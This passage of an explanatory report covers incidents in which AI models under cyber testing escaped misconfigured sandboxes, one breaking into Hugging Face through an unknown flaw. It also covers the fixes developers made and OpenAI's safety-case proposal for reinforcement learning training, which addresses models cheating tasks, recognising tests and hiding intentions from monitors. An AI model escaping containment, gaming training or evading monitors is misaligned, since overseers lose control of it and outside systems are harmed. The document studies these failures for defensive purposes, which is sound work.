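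*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, describes all of these disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had checked that the fictional company's name did not belong to a real one, but missed a little-known website. In an interview with The Record, the critic Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

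Anthropic's account supports him. Its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the shared name explains only one of them. The open internet connection contributed to all three, and to OpenAI's and Meta's cases. In Rausand's terms, the misconfiguration was the root cause and the shared contractor was the coupling factor. Three developers that seemed to be running separate safety tests all depended on one company's network settings. If each had treated the others' clean records as independent evidence about Irregular, all three would have been reassured by records that missed the same fault.

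The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw in an environment that had been correctly set up to be sealed. A check of the settings would have caught Irregular's mistake but not that flaw.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Before restarting them, it built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access or attempts to leave the test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It searched the records of other recent tests and found more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the test environment. These count as near misses under the rules in the table of warning signs.

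Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, which is a proof test at the shortest useful interval. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should ensure the exercise has a solution, because models that cannot reach the intended target look for other targets. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

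Irregular also plans to recheck the fictional names before each run, since someone can register a real website under a name that was free when the engineers chose it. A check at the design stage would miss a later registration, which can happen without any change to the test itself.

Live monitoring is difficult because the models are supposed to attack something. Irregular says that existing monitors flag most of the permitted attacks, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches every real incident and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other runs. In 10,000 runs, staff would get about 100 false alarms for one real incident. Staff who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too, so a monitor that ends the run automatically may protect better than one that only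 notifies a person.

### Safety cases before training

These changes concern tests of finished or nearly finished models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should also have to justify continuing to train a model. They would do this in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

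OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea to *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and whatever earns a high score is strengthened. The company wants structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

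The proposal asks for evidence about three layers:

| Layer | Evidence and checks |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Automated and human review of the training tasks; repair of tasks that a model can cheat on; measurements of whether the model recognises that it is being tested, with limits that block further training |
| Containment | Several barriers around the model and the computers it runs on; repeated attempts to break out, using versions of the model from the training run; records that nobody can alter |
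| Monitoring | A live system that catches known kinds of misbehaviour; a deadline for answering priority alerts, after which the run pauses automatically |

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders scoring the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training might teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors, and a fault in the first layer would disable the third.

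The Chinese article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the most detail on who would judge the evidence. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new flaw undermines the safety case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

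That last requirement fills a gap that the Irregular incidents exposed. A developer who writes down that training is safe because the environment is sealed has also recorded that training should stop if the environment turns out not to be sealed. The vetoes are less reassuring, because the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company. If three reviewers each missed 30 per cent of seriously flawed safety cases, and their misses were independent, all three would miss only 2.7 per cent. If half of each reviewer's misses came from evidence that the document left out, all three would miss about 15 per cent. The dissenting report and the auditors help only if they bring in evidence that the training team did not supply.

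As 卜 and The Indian Express describe them, the guidelines list checks and practices but set no target frequency, so reviewers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, does not know whether the plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

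By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring then. It now thinks it can train its most advanced models responsibly only without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet from inside the isolated environment.
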